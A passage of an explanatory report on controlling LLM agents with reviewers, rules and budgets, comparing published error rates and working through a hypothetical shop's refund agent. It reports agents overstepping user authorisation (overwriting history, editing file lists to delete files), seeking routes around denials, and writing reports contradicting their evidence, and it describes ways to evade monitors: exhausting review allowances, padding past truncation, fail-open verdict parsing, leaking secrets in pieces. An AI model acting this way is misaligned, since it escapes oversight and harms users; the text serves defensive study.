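Each of these actions could be legitimate, depending on whether someone still needs the file, who runs the web address, and whether the task requires the settings. The reviewer had none of this information. It also lacked the task context to judge the four commands it wrongly blocked. Fokou accepts such errors in exchange for a reviewer that reads less hostile text, and suggests better instructions or extra rules for the three misses. A rule against `env` would also block programmers who need it.

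The 98.9% block rate probably overstates how well Parallax would do against new attacks. Fokou designed the system, assembled the attacks and ran the tests alone. After early tests exposed gaps, such as unprotected password files, Fokou closed them with new rules and 17 more patterns before measuring the final results. The score therefore partly reflects how well the rules fit these test cases. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, as the tests by Ma and colleagues showed.

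Zero wrongful blocks in 50 actions is compatible with a true wrongful-block rate of about 6%, even if those actions are typical of real work. In the strictest setting, the LLM reviewer wrongly blocked four commands that follow the same path in the default setting. Fokou attributes the difference to variation in the model's answers from run to run, so another run of the default setting could have blocked some of them too.

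### Error rates in deployed coding agents

Claude Code and Codex provide evidence from real use. In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project require no review. Other actions go through a quick check that leans toward blocking, and those it flags receive a second review with written reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
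| Legitimate actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions missed, among 52 real ones that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

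*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with 128 requests that were ambiguous but not hostile, such as a request to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range that included other people's jobs. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of them unauthorised, and auto mode let 81.0% of the unauthorised changes through.

Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw 93 of the changes, because they were file edits inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it sometimes edited the list of those files instead, which had the same effect in the test environment. Of the 160 changes it did see, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, so mislabelling is unlikely to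 explain such high error rates.

Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. The same reviewer can have very different error rates on different work, so the shop would have to measure its reviewer on its own emails, including ones where it is unclear what the customer wants.

Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a language model reviews only those that need to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues found that this reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a rough estimate of its false alarms, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When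 destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the figure for prompt-injection attacks falls to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer classified some of those actions as too minor to block.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parallax, default, whole gate | 1.1% | 0 of 50 |
| Parallax, strictest, whole gate | 0 of 280 | 36% |
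| Auto mode, Anthropic's first tests | 17% real, 5.7% synthetic | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests it reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review, OpenAI's tests | 9.7% beyond the user's wishes, 0.7% prompt injection | 0.9% |

Parallax has the lowest miss rate outside the narrow prompt-injection test, but it was tested mostly on attacks whose actions are recognisably dangerous. The deployed reviewers do worst on actions that are dangerous only because nobody authorised them. Parallax's reviewer has no access to the user's request, so it would have no basis for judging whether such actions were authorised.

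An operator should also compare a model reviewer with the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval prompt containing a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual, but Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of prompts.

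The safety company Apollo Research then attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed. This is better evidence of a general improvement than a retest on known failures would be.

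Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without a reviewer, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much the reviewer contributed. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. Some attacks may never have triggered a review, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

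### Why most blocks are false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if hostile actions are rare. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are hostile. The reviewer misses 5% of hostile actions and blocks 1% of legitimate ones. It then blocks

10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9.5 + 99.9 ≈ 109 actions,

and fewer than 10 of them are hostile. In general, if a share h of all actions is hostile, m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

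h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f].

Here it is 8.7%. The next table shows how it changes when the shop improves one thing at a time.

| Change | Hostile actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked | Share of blocks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| Reviewer misses nothing | 10 | 99.9 | 9.1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.4% | 9.5 | 40.0 | 19% |
| Rules settle 9,280 legitimate actions first | 9.5 | 7.1 | 57% |

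Catching every hostile action hardly changes the share. Sending the reviewer fewer legitimate actions helps most. In an illustrative example by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer sees the other 720 and denies seven. The agent then finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

The last row assumes that all ten hostile actions are among the 720 that reach the reviewer. An attack that the rules let through never reaches the reviewer, as happened with the file edits in the study by Ji and colleagues. The shop can safely exempt order lookups from review if they reveal nothing to outsiders. It would be a mistake to exempt all refunds under $50 just because most are legitimate.

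The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. At a rate of 0.4%, a coding session with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's agent usually recovers with one retry, so users can tolerate this. At the shop, a blocked refund might make the customer wait a day for an employee.

If the shop sends all 109 blocks to an employee, about 11 of every 12 will be harmless. An employee who overturns blocks all day may start doing it by habit, like the testers who missed most dangerous commands. The employee should at least see the order record and the reason for the block, and the shop could occasionally insert known bad cases to measure how many the employee catches.

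### When a second reviewer helps

The shop could add a second reviewer and carry out an action only if both allow it. If each misses 5% of hostile actions and their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the two have the same miss rate m and their errors have a correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. At that correlation, about 1.25% of hostile actions get past both reviewers, five times as many as if their errors were independent. The combined false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%, because either reviewer can block an action and their false alarms mostly add up. In the shop's 10,000 actions, the second reviewer would catch 0.4 more hostile actions on average and block 78 more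 legitimate ones.

Adding more judges helps only up to a limit. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, n judges provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives the 3.5 that Hossain and colleagues report. At that correlation, the total stays below 1/0.21, or about 4.8, however many judges an operator adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a stronger overlap, with nine judges worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones.

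Choosing better models or different suppliers may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper kind of model judge, erred in the same places, and that using one kind to check the other brought only small gains.

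These four studies concern models that evaluate answers or texts, so the correlations they found may not hold for tool calls. Jing and colleagues tested combinations of reviewers on 1,215 access requests with known correct answers. Of these requests, 448 were forbidden and 767 were lawful. Safeguard is an OpenAI model that checks content against a written policy.

| Reviewers that must all allow | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
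|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding the 27B model to the weak 9B model removes 260 wrong approvals but only eight lawful ones. An operator who already has the 27B model gains nothing by adding the 9B model and loses 109 lawful approvals. Adding Safeguard to the 27B model removes its only wrong approval and blocks 171 more lawful requests.

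More than a third of the requests in this test were forbidden, a far larger share than the shop would see. If the test's error rates applied to the shop's 10,000 actions, adding Safeguard would stop about 0.02 more hostile actions and block about 2,200 more legitimate ones. The rate of wrong approvals is very uncertain because it is based on a single case, but even if it were 100 times higher, adding Safeguard would stop only about two more hostile actions.

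A person's errors can also overlap with a model's. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six of those 116 (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. This is probably because some commands look harmless to both people and the model. A company that plans for people to catch what the model misses should therefore expect them to do worse on those cases than on dangerous actions in general.

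Checks are more likely to make different errors if they use different evidence. In auto mode, a separate scan reads tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them, while the reviewer never sees those results. An attack hidden in a web page would have to get past the scan and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that hasn't read the page. Fokou makes a similar argument for combining fixed patterns with a language model, since text that misleads the model is still likely to match at least one of the patterns.

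The shop can combine its rule check, which relies on the order record, with an LLM reviewer that reads the email. The reviewer can catch a refund that the customer never requested. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle is broken can still pass both checks, because neither has evidence of the kettle's condition.

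## What happens when the budget runs out

An agent that runs out of money can't make another model call, so it stops proposing actions. When the LLM reviewer runs out of reviews, the agent keeps proposing actions, and the runtime has to handle them without a review.

A control fails closed if the runtime blocks an action whenever it can't complete the check, and fails open if the runtime allows the action. Crashes and lost connections can also stop a check from completing, but an attacker can use up the budget on purpose.

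### When the agent's money runs out

Once an email has used up its $0.50, the shop can choose between these responses:

| Choice | What the runtime does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Block | ends the request | the customer, whose problem remains |
| Allow | lets the agent continue past the cap | the shop, with no limit on the bill |
| Queue | resumes the request later with new money | the customer, who waits, and the shop if the agent was stuck in a loop |
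| Fall back to rules | sends a standard reply written in advance | the customer, if the reply doesn't help |
| Ask a person | passes the email to an employee | the shop, in wages |

Passing the email on to an employee is sensible for the roughly 1% of honest requests that reach the cap, but it works badly during an attack. Each email takes $0.40 of the employee's time, so a thousand hostile emails that reach the cap add $400 in wages to the $500 that the shop pays for the model.

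Some gateways can also switch to a cheaper model. Zuplo, which sells such a gateway, lets an operator send requests that exceed a limit to a fallback model instead of rejecting them. The cap then limits total spending only if the fallback model has its own cap. Zuplo's budgets also fail open by default. That suits a company that would rather overspend than interrupt its service, but a company that uses the cap to defend against attackers should want it to fail closed.

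### When the reviews run out

Suppose the shop allows its reviewer 100 reviews a day, for a total of $1. It receives 40 honest emails a day, and each needs two reviews, one for the refund and one for the reply. One morning a stranger sends 100 short questions about delivery times. Each question gets a reply that needs a review, so the allowance is used up before the kettle customer writes in.

| Choice | What happens to her refund | Who bears the loss |
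|---|---|---|
| Block | the runtime refuses it until the next day | honest customers |
| Allow | it goes through without a review, like every other action | the shop, and any customer whose address leaks |
| Queue | it waits for the next day's reviews | honest customers, and more of them each day if the attack continues |
| Fall back to rules | it goes through if it meets stricter written rules | the shop for wrong refunds within the rules, and customers whose requests fall outside them |
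| Ask a person | an employee decides | the shop, in wages |

Queuing works if the stranger comes only once. If the stranger returns every day, 180 actions arrive each day and the reviewer handles 100, so the queue grows by 80 a day.

Falling back to rules works best if the shop has written a separate set for when the budget runs out. The usual rule check relies on the reviewer to notice refunds that no customer requested. Without a reviewer, the shop could lower the refund limit from $100 to $20 and permit only standard replies. The kettle customer would then have to wait for her $40, but the agent could still refund a $15 claim right away.

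*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. An agent that is blocked because no reviews remain may therefore switch to actions that don't need review. The runtime should end the request when reviews run out instead of returning one denial after another.

The shop should also ask whether a limit of 100 reviews saves any money. Suppose that one proposed refund in 1,000 is hostile and would cost $40, and that the reviewer catches 95% of hostile refunds. A review then prevents an average loss of

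0.001 × 0.95 × $40 = 3.8 cents.

If the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate refunds and each mistake costs a dollar to sort out, the benefit of each review falls by about one cent, to 2.8 cents, which is still more than the one cent the review costs. Under these assumptions, the shop loses money whenever it skips a review, so it should set the allowance far above what a busy day requires and use it only as an emergency stop.

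### Parallax's 100 reviews a day

Parallax, the layered gate described in the previous section, allows 100 model reviews a day by default. This limit caps the cost of reviewing, but it also lets an attacker use up the reviews and leave the system without a reviewer for the rest of the day. Fokou writes that the limit prevents attackers from exhausting the budget, but it only prevents them from driving up the operator's spending. In the attack Fokou describes, someone floods the system with actions that need a review and then submits a harmful one. Anyone who knows the default setting knows how many reviews to provoke.

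OpenParallax, Fokou's implementation of the design, has other limits that slow the attack. According to its *Resource & Rate Limiting*, the runtime accepts at most 30 actions a minute and ends the agent's loop after 25 rounds of tool calls per message. If each round contains one action that needs a review, an attacker needs four messages and a little over three minutes to use up 100 reviews. The review count resets at midnight, so an attack just after midnight could remove the reviewer for most of a day.

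Fokou's paper and the program's documentation differ on what happens once the budget runs out. In the paper, Parallax falls back to its rules and classifiers, and Fokou calls the system "safe, not merely degraded" in this state. According to OpenParallax's *Tier 2*, the program by default blocks every action that needs a review. If an operator chooses to fail open instead, the program allows these actions and logs them with a lower confidence of 0.5, which helps anyone who audits the log later.

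Blocking is safe, but it leaves the agent able to do little. In the default setting, the agent can't write, delete, move or copy files, send emails or messages, or make web requests without the reviewer.

The claim that rules and classifiers are safe by themselves conflicts with Fokou's results. This is how Fokou divides the blocked attacks among the layers:

| Layer | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
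| Written rules | 43 |
| Classifiers | 163 |
| LLM reviewer | 73 |
| Person | 1 |
| Total | 280 |

Fokou concludes from the first two rows, which make up 73.6% of the total, that the system remains safe without the reviewer. But if the runtime allowed everything it would normally send to the reviewer, up to 73 of the 280 attacks, or 26%, would get through. The number might be lower because some of those attacks had reached the reviewer without going through the classifiers, which might catch some of them.

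The total of 280 fits the strictest setting, because the default setting blocked only 277 attacks. An OpenParallax page on the test reports also assigns the counts to a run in the strictest setting. But OpenParallax's *Methodology* assigns them to the default run, in which case they must include the three attacks that the reviewer let through. Either way, the reviewer blocked at least 70 attacks. If the counts come from the strictest setting, the reviewer's share is probably larger in the default setting, because seven types of action skip the trained classifier there and go to the reviewer.

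Fokou reports no test with an exhausted allowance. OpenParallax's *Test Suite Layout* lists budget exhaustion among the attacks on the gate itself, but that group has only 26 cases, each submitting one action. *Reproducing Run-013*, OpenParallax's instructions for repeating the default test, lists about 70 reviewer calls, so the test did not use up its allowance of 100.

An abandoned configuration comes closest to such a test. OpenParallax's *Run History* describes a run in which the seven types of action skipped both the trained classifier and the reviewer, so only the hand-written patterns checked them. Attacks got through in six of the nine categories. Fokou then sent these actions to the reviewer, and this became the default setting. If an operator lets the default setting fall back to running without a reviewer, the system would be close to the abandoned configuration. Switching the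 trained classifier back on for the seven types would help, but it would also cause many false alarms.

OpenParallax also fails open in two less visible places. If the reviewer's answer contains the secret string but gives a verdict that the program doesn't recognise, such as "DENY" instead of "BLOCK", the program treats the verdict as permission. If the trained classifier isn't installed, the program continues with the patterns alone and logs one warning per session. In a run without the classifier, the success rate rose from zero to 100% for disguised or encoded attacks and from zero to 96% for attacks through sub-agents.

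### A shared allowance and separate ones

At the shop, one stranger could use up every review because all customers shared one allowance. Suppose the shop instead gives each customer four reviews a day, enough for two requests. The stranger's fifth question then gets no review, which leaves 96 reviews for the honest customers, who need 80.

A cap of four reviews per customer works only if the stranger can't easily pose as other customers. If accounts are free, the stranger can open 25 and use up all 100 reviews. The shop could remove the shared cap, but then someone with 10,000 accounts could run up a bill of $400 a day. The runtime also has to identify customers by login, or the stranger could write in the kettle customer's name and use up her four reviews before she needs them.

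It is better to split the shared total according to how hard an account is to get. The shop could reserve 80 reviews for customers with a paid order and leave 20 for everyone else. Free accounts can then use up only those 20, however many the attacker creates. To use up the other 80, he needs 20 accounts with purchases, which costs him something even if he later returns the goods.

Nested limits make it harder to understand why a request failed. Zuplo checks an application's own limit, its team's limit and the gateway's limit, so a limit that doesn't appear in the application's settings can block a request. At the shop, a customer with three reviews left could still be refused because other people had used up the total. The runtime should record which limit blocked the request, or an employee may spend an hour investigating the wrong customer.

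### Input too long for the reviewer

A reviewer has a token limit for each review and a daily allowance. Suppose the shop's reviewer can read 10,000 tokens per review, and a customer sends an email that quotes 40,000 tokens of correspondence. The agent uses a model with a higher limit and reads the whole email.

The simplest solution is to give the reviewer only the first 10,000 tokens, but this partly fails open, because the runtime allows an action after the reviewer has checked only a quarter of the evidence. An attacker can fill the first 10,000 tokens with harmless text and put the hostile line after it. If the reviewer sees the beginning and the end instead, the attacker can put the line in the middle. The reviewer can't be relied on to notice the omission, because a model can't distinguish material that has dropped out from material that never existed, as Noumi and colleagues observe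 of agents with full context windows. The runtime therefore has to count the tokens and treat an overlong input as a check it could not complete.

Refusing the input is safe. If the proposed action is too long, refusal causes little trouble because the agent can write a shorter reply, but if the customer's email is too long, an employee has to read it or the customer has to send a shorter one.

The runtime can also split the input into batches. Noumi and colleagues describe a method for large software projects that fills each batch to only about half the model's capacity and passes a summary from each batch to the next. Each summary loses some detail. If each keeps a fraction λ of the important facts, λ^(m−1) of the first batch's important facts remain when the model reads batch m. The shop's 40,000 tokens make eight batches of 5,000, so with λ at 0.9, 48% of those facts remain at the eighth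 batch. A hostile instruction in an early batch could also influence that batch's summary and, through it, all later summaries.

The reviewer could instead judge each part separately, with the runtime blocking the action if any part looks hostile. This requires no summary, but a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate per part would wrongly block 7.7% of honest eight-part emails, assuming independent errors. It could also miss an attack whose parts look harmless on their own. Both ways of splitting use eight reviews per decision, so 13 long emails would exhaust the daily allowance of 100 reviews. Refusal is better for the shop, since few honest customers write 40,000 tokens, but a law firm whose agent reads contracts would have to split them.

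Refused inputs need their own category in the shop's records. Noumi and colleagues discuss a similar problem in security testing, where some tools record an attack as failed when the scoring model could not evaluate the response. This biases the results most for the most evasive and severe responses. If the shop counted every overlong email as a blocked attack, its reviewer would look more effective than it is.

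### People as the last resort

An attacker can also use up the limited time of the employees who approve actions. In addition to the five-minute timeout on each approval prompt, OpenParallax has a default limit of ten prompts an hour. After that, it denies any action that needs human approval without asking anyone. This protects people from a flood of prompts, but an attacker who triggers ten ambiguous actions an hour can keep legitimate actions from reaching a person.

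These numbers suit one user at a computer. If the shop's reviews ran out and every action went to an employee, the 80 actions from honest customers would alone reach the limit of ten an hour over an eight-hour day. For email, the shop could let prompts wait until the next working day, as long as it denies any that are still unanswered by then.

Fokou tested this layer with 12 cases. Four reached the approval step, where the test program supplied the human's decisions. The test confirms that the layer carries out a decision correctly, but it doesn't measure how well people decide.

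In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers described in the previous section missed more dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Anthropic also found that real users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a particular action. People may find plans easier to judge or have more opinions about them, but the difference suggests that users don't approve everything by reflex.

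Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 user reports about agents that work with files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some reports involved both. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in that script.

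Fewer prompts don't necessarily produce better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often participants approved actions that went beyond their task. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%). Those in another group, who first wrote permission policies and then saw prompts only for actions the policies referred to them, approved 133 of 199 (66.8%). This doesn't prove that writing a policy makes people careless, because the policies had already filtered which actions led to a prompt. But the policy group also blocked less overreach overall, by 25 percentage points in the initial randomised sample.

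*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different rules for when a system should ask for approval, assuming that fatigue makes each approval in a session more likely than the last. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking of the rules depended on the assumed strength of fatigue, so the simulation can't establish which rule is best. It does illustrate that an operator who removes prompts has to keep those for the actions attackers use.

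This is a reason for the shop not to send every unreviewed action to an employee. It could use the stricter rules to decide small refunds and standard replies, and ask an employee only about larger refunds. Each prompt to the employee should show the amount, the order record and the customer's own words.

### Stopping midway

A budget can also run out between two steps that belong together. Suppose the agent has refunded the kettle and reaches the $0.50 cap before it can reply. The customer has her money but doesn't know it, so she writes again and starts another request. It would be worse if the agent canceled an order and stopped before issuing the refund, because the customer would have neither the kettle nor her $40.

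The shop can prevent most such cases by reserving enough budget for the whole sequence. Before the runtime issues the refund, it sets aside money for the reply, about 5 cents at the prices used earlier, and one review each for the refund and the reply. If any of these is unavailable, it leaves the refund to an employee. The reserve lowers the amount available for ordinary work from $0.50 to $0.45, and a programmer has to specify which actions belong together.

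The agent could use the reserved money to report what it has done, but its report may be wrong. Noumi and colleagues describe a security scan in which the agent's final report contradicted its own earlier evidence and described files that it had never opened. The early evidence had dropped out of the agent's context, and no error message appeared. An agent that has read hostile text may also repeat it in the report. Ordinary code can report more reliably and without using any tokens. The runtime records every action it carries out, so it can send the customer a standard message that confirms the refund and promises a reply from an employee. It can then send that employee the record.

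Some half-finished work is reversible. Before Parallax overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy that a user can restore. Fokou notes that this doesn't work for sent emails or for actions on other companies' systems. Refunds can't be undone this way either. Agents should therefore do reversible steps first and leave payments and emails until last.

Parallax also limits the saved copies, keeping 100 by default for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an attacker who damages a file and then triggers 100 trivial changes could make it delete the copy the user needs. An operator can protect important copies by storing them separately from copies of routine changes.

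## Harmful actions that stay within the limits

A cap on what each request consumes limits the damage only if damage grows with consumption, and often it doesn't. The shop's cap of $0.50 limits what it pays its model provider. Refunds come out of a different account, and proposing a $100 refund takes no more tokens than proposing a $1 refund.

The loss from a request has this bound:

loss ≤ N × L

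N is the number of harmful actions the runtime permits, and L is the largest loss one of them can cause. A cap on tokens or model spending bounds N only loosely and doesn't bound L at all.

### How many actions, and how large

If each refund call costs $0.01 in tokens, a $0.50 cap covers 50 of them. At $100 each, those refunds total $5,000, or ten thousand times the cap. The shop's rule check makes this harder to exploit because it limits refunds to $100 per order and to the card used for the purchase. The agent would have to refund 50 different orders, and an attacker who wanted the money would need to have placed those orders himself. But neither control stops the agent from refunding 50 orders in response to one email.

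Even 50 isn't a firm limit, because a model can propose several tool calls in one response. If a refund proposal takes 100 output tokens, each extra one costs about a tenth of a cent at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 price quoted earlier, so $0.50 could pay for more than 400. The same cap also allows more refunds as models get cheaper. If the shop switches to a model at half the price, a manipulated agent can issue twice as many.

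The shop can limit N directly by allowing one refund per request, which reduces the largest loss to $100. A customer who returns two orders in one email then has to send a second email.

Some tools have no natural limit on L. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems in which language models trade options. A trader who sells a call option promises to sell a share later at a fixed price. If he doesn't own the share, he has to buy it at the market price, so his possible loss is unlimited. In three of the systems, all interfaces to brokers, a single tool call could open such a position on the customer's account, with no gate and no limit outside the model. Limiting the agent to one trade would not cap the loss. Two other products ask the customer to approve every order but still permit unlimited losses, because approval doesn't limit what an approved order can lose. In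 a system called Theta Desk, the model can only veto trades, so it can't cause such a loss by itself.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a ceiling on what any single action by a refund-issuing agent may cost without a person's approval. The ceiling applies however confident the agent is, and people outside the development team set and review it. The shop's $100 limit is such a ceiling. The same work notes that many actions below the ceiling can still add up to a large loss.

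A simulation in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) illustrates how little a fixed cap may achieve. It compared a refund agent under a fixed cap with one that had a limited budget and had to set aside a reserve from it for each action, based on the action's risk. Losses in the simulation include a charge for wrongly refusing legitimate customers.

| Control | Share of its authority the agent could use | Mean loss |
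|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 400 reserve units | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 reserve units | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 reserve units | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap reduced the loss by only 5%. A budget of 700 left the agent about as much authority as the fixed cap did but halved the loss, while a budget of 1,000 was too large to have any effect. The dollar figures depend on the loss that the simulation assigned to each mistake, so the shop would have to repeat the exercise with its own loss estimates.

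### Harm split over many requests

With one refund per request, a single email can cost the shop at most $100, but a thousand emails can cost it $100,000. None of these requests comes near its cap, and the rule check adds up refunds only within an order, so it doesn't help if each email concerns a different order.

The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds across requests. If each of its usual 40 emails a day leads to a $40 refund, it pays out $1,600 a day. With a daily limit of $2,500 on all refunds, the thousand emails can cost the shop at most $2,500 on the day they arrive.

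Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the same problem in a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company was willing to put $250,000 at risk. A price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order passed its own checks, but the total at risk exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents and the same $250,000 tolerance, the average was 48 times the tolerance.

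A shared ledger kept every run within the tolerance by applying the earlier reservation method to losses. Before each order, it set aside a cautious estimate of the money the company could not recover.

When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the individual cap, the separate checks let all of it through. The ledger let through only $459,000, however small the orders were. This exceeded its $250,000 limit because the ledger counted only 52% of each order's price, on the assumption that the company could usually recover the rest. A circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once the observed loss reached the tolerance worked less well. When its information was 50 time steps old, the loss reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

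The ledger did so well partly because the simulation gave it correct estimates. The company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, and in 77% when attackers passed off final payments as refundable. The shop has an easier task because it knows the amount of every refund and can charge the full amount to the total.

As with reviews, an attacker who uses up the daily total makes honest customers wait. In the simulation, purchases stalled after the price alert until the budget refilled. When each workflow had its own share of the budget and one misbehaved, another completed 89% of its purchases instead of 48%. The shop could likewise reserve part of its daily total for customers with a long purchase history.

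An attacker can also wait for the total to reset. In a test with three budget periods, an attacker who spread his transactions over all three got 72% of them through. The shop's limit of $2,500 a day allows $17,500 a week, so the shop should also set a weekly limit below that.

A single planted instruction can cause harm across many requests. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed public records of agents that read the same planted instruction while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents exposed to a given instruction took the same kind of outside action. A hostile line on the courier's tracking page would reach every request in which the agent looks up a parcel, so the shop can't treat these requests as independent risks.

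Some systems can already cap totals. In *AGATE* (2026), a permission can limit the amount of each call, the total amount and the number of uses. If the runtime can't determine the amount of a payment, the permission doesn't cover it. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource a damage score and deducts it from a cumulative budget before the agent acts. A sub-agent receives no more than its parent has left, so an attacker who takes over the sub-agent can do only as much scored damage as its remaining permissions and budget allow.

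Developers have to make sure that such a total accumulates. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, the reference code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, checks a payment against a cumulative budget only if the developer stores earlier payments and supplies their sum. Without that sum, two payments that each fit the budget will both pass, even if together they exceed it.

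### A secret needs only one message

Capping the total works for refunds because the losses add up, but leaking the same secret twice does no more harm than leaking it once. If a hostile email gets the agent to include another customer's address in its reply, the first reply reveals the whole address, so lowering the permitted number of replies from fifty to one doesn't reduce the harm from that leak. The shop also can't recover an address as it might recover a payment, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that data exposure is hard to express in money.

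Limiting what the agent can read is more useful. If the runtime lets it look up only one order per request, and only an order that belongs to the logged-in customer, the agent has no other customer's address to reveal.

An attacker can also extract a secret in pieces. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a six-digit code, because the code has a million possible values and twenty answers can distinguish slightly more than that. A filter that looks for the code in outgoing messages would not find it in any of those replies. Limiting replies helps against this kind of leak only if the limit applies across requests.

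### Relative security

Dongol studies which controls prevent leaks caused by prompt injection. Leaks are hard to define because useful agents disclose private information on purpose. For example, Alice may want her assistant to answer every meeting request with her calendar. A classical standard called noninterference requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, so it would reject this assistant. Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys an injection would also be too strict, because an email that says "send your calendar" gets the attacker nothing that an ordinary meeting request would not.

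Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent whose model never follows instructions in outside text. Both agents execute the same plan, fixed before any outside text arrives, under the same runtime monitor. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection reveals nothing beyond what the reference agent would reveal.

The formal definition concerns pairs of runs. A pair leaks if the attacker sends the same input in both runs, the private data differ, and he observes different results, which let him tell the two sets of private data apart. For every leaking pair of the real agent, the reference agent must have a leaking pair that starts from the same memory and distinguishes the same two sets of private data. The attacker may need different input to produce that pair.

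Under this definition, the calendar assistant is relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request reveals the same calendar as the injection. It would not be relatively secure if it also held a password reset code from another task and obeyed an attacker who wrote "also include the reset code", because the plan never sends the code.

The test lets the reference agent receive a different input, so it can pass an injection that reveals more than the plan would. For example, a plan might let a stranger guess a secret number and tell him only whether he is right. An injection that makes the agent send the whole number still passes, because the stranger could have distinguished any two numbers by guessing one of them, although he would have had to know which one to guess. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this injection because the reference agent's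 input can't depend on the secret.

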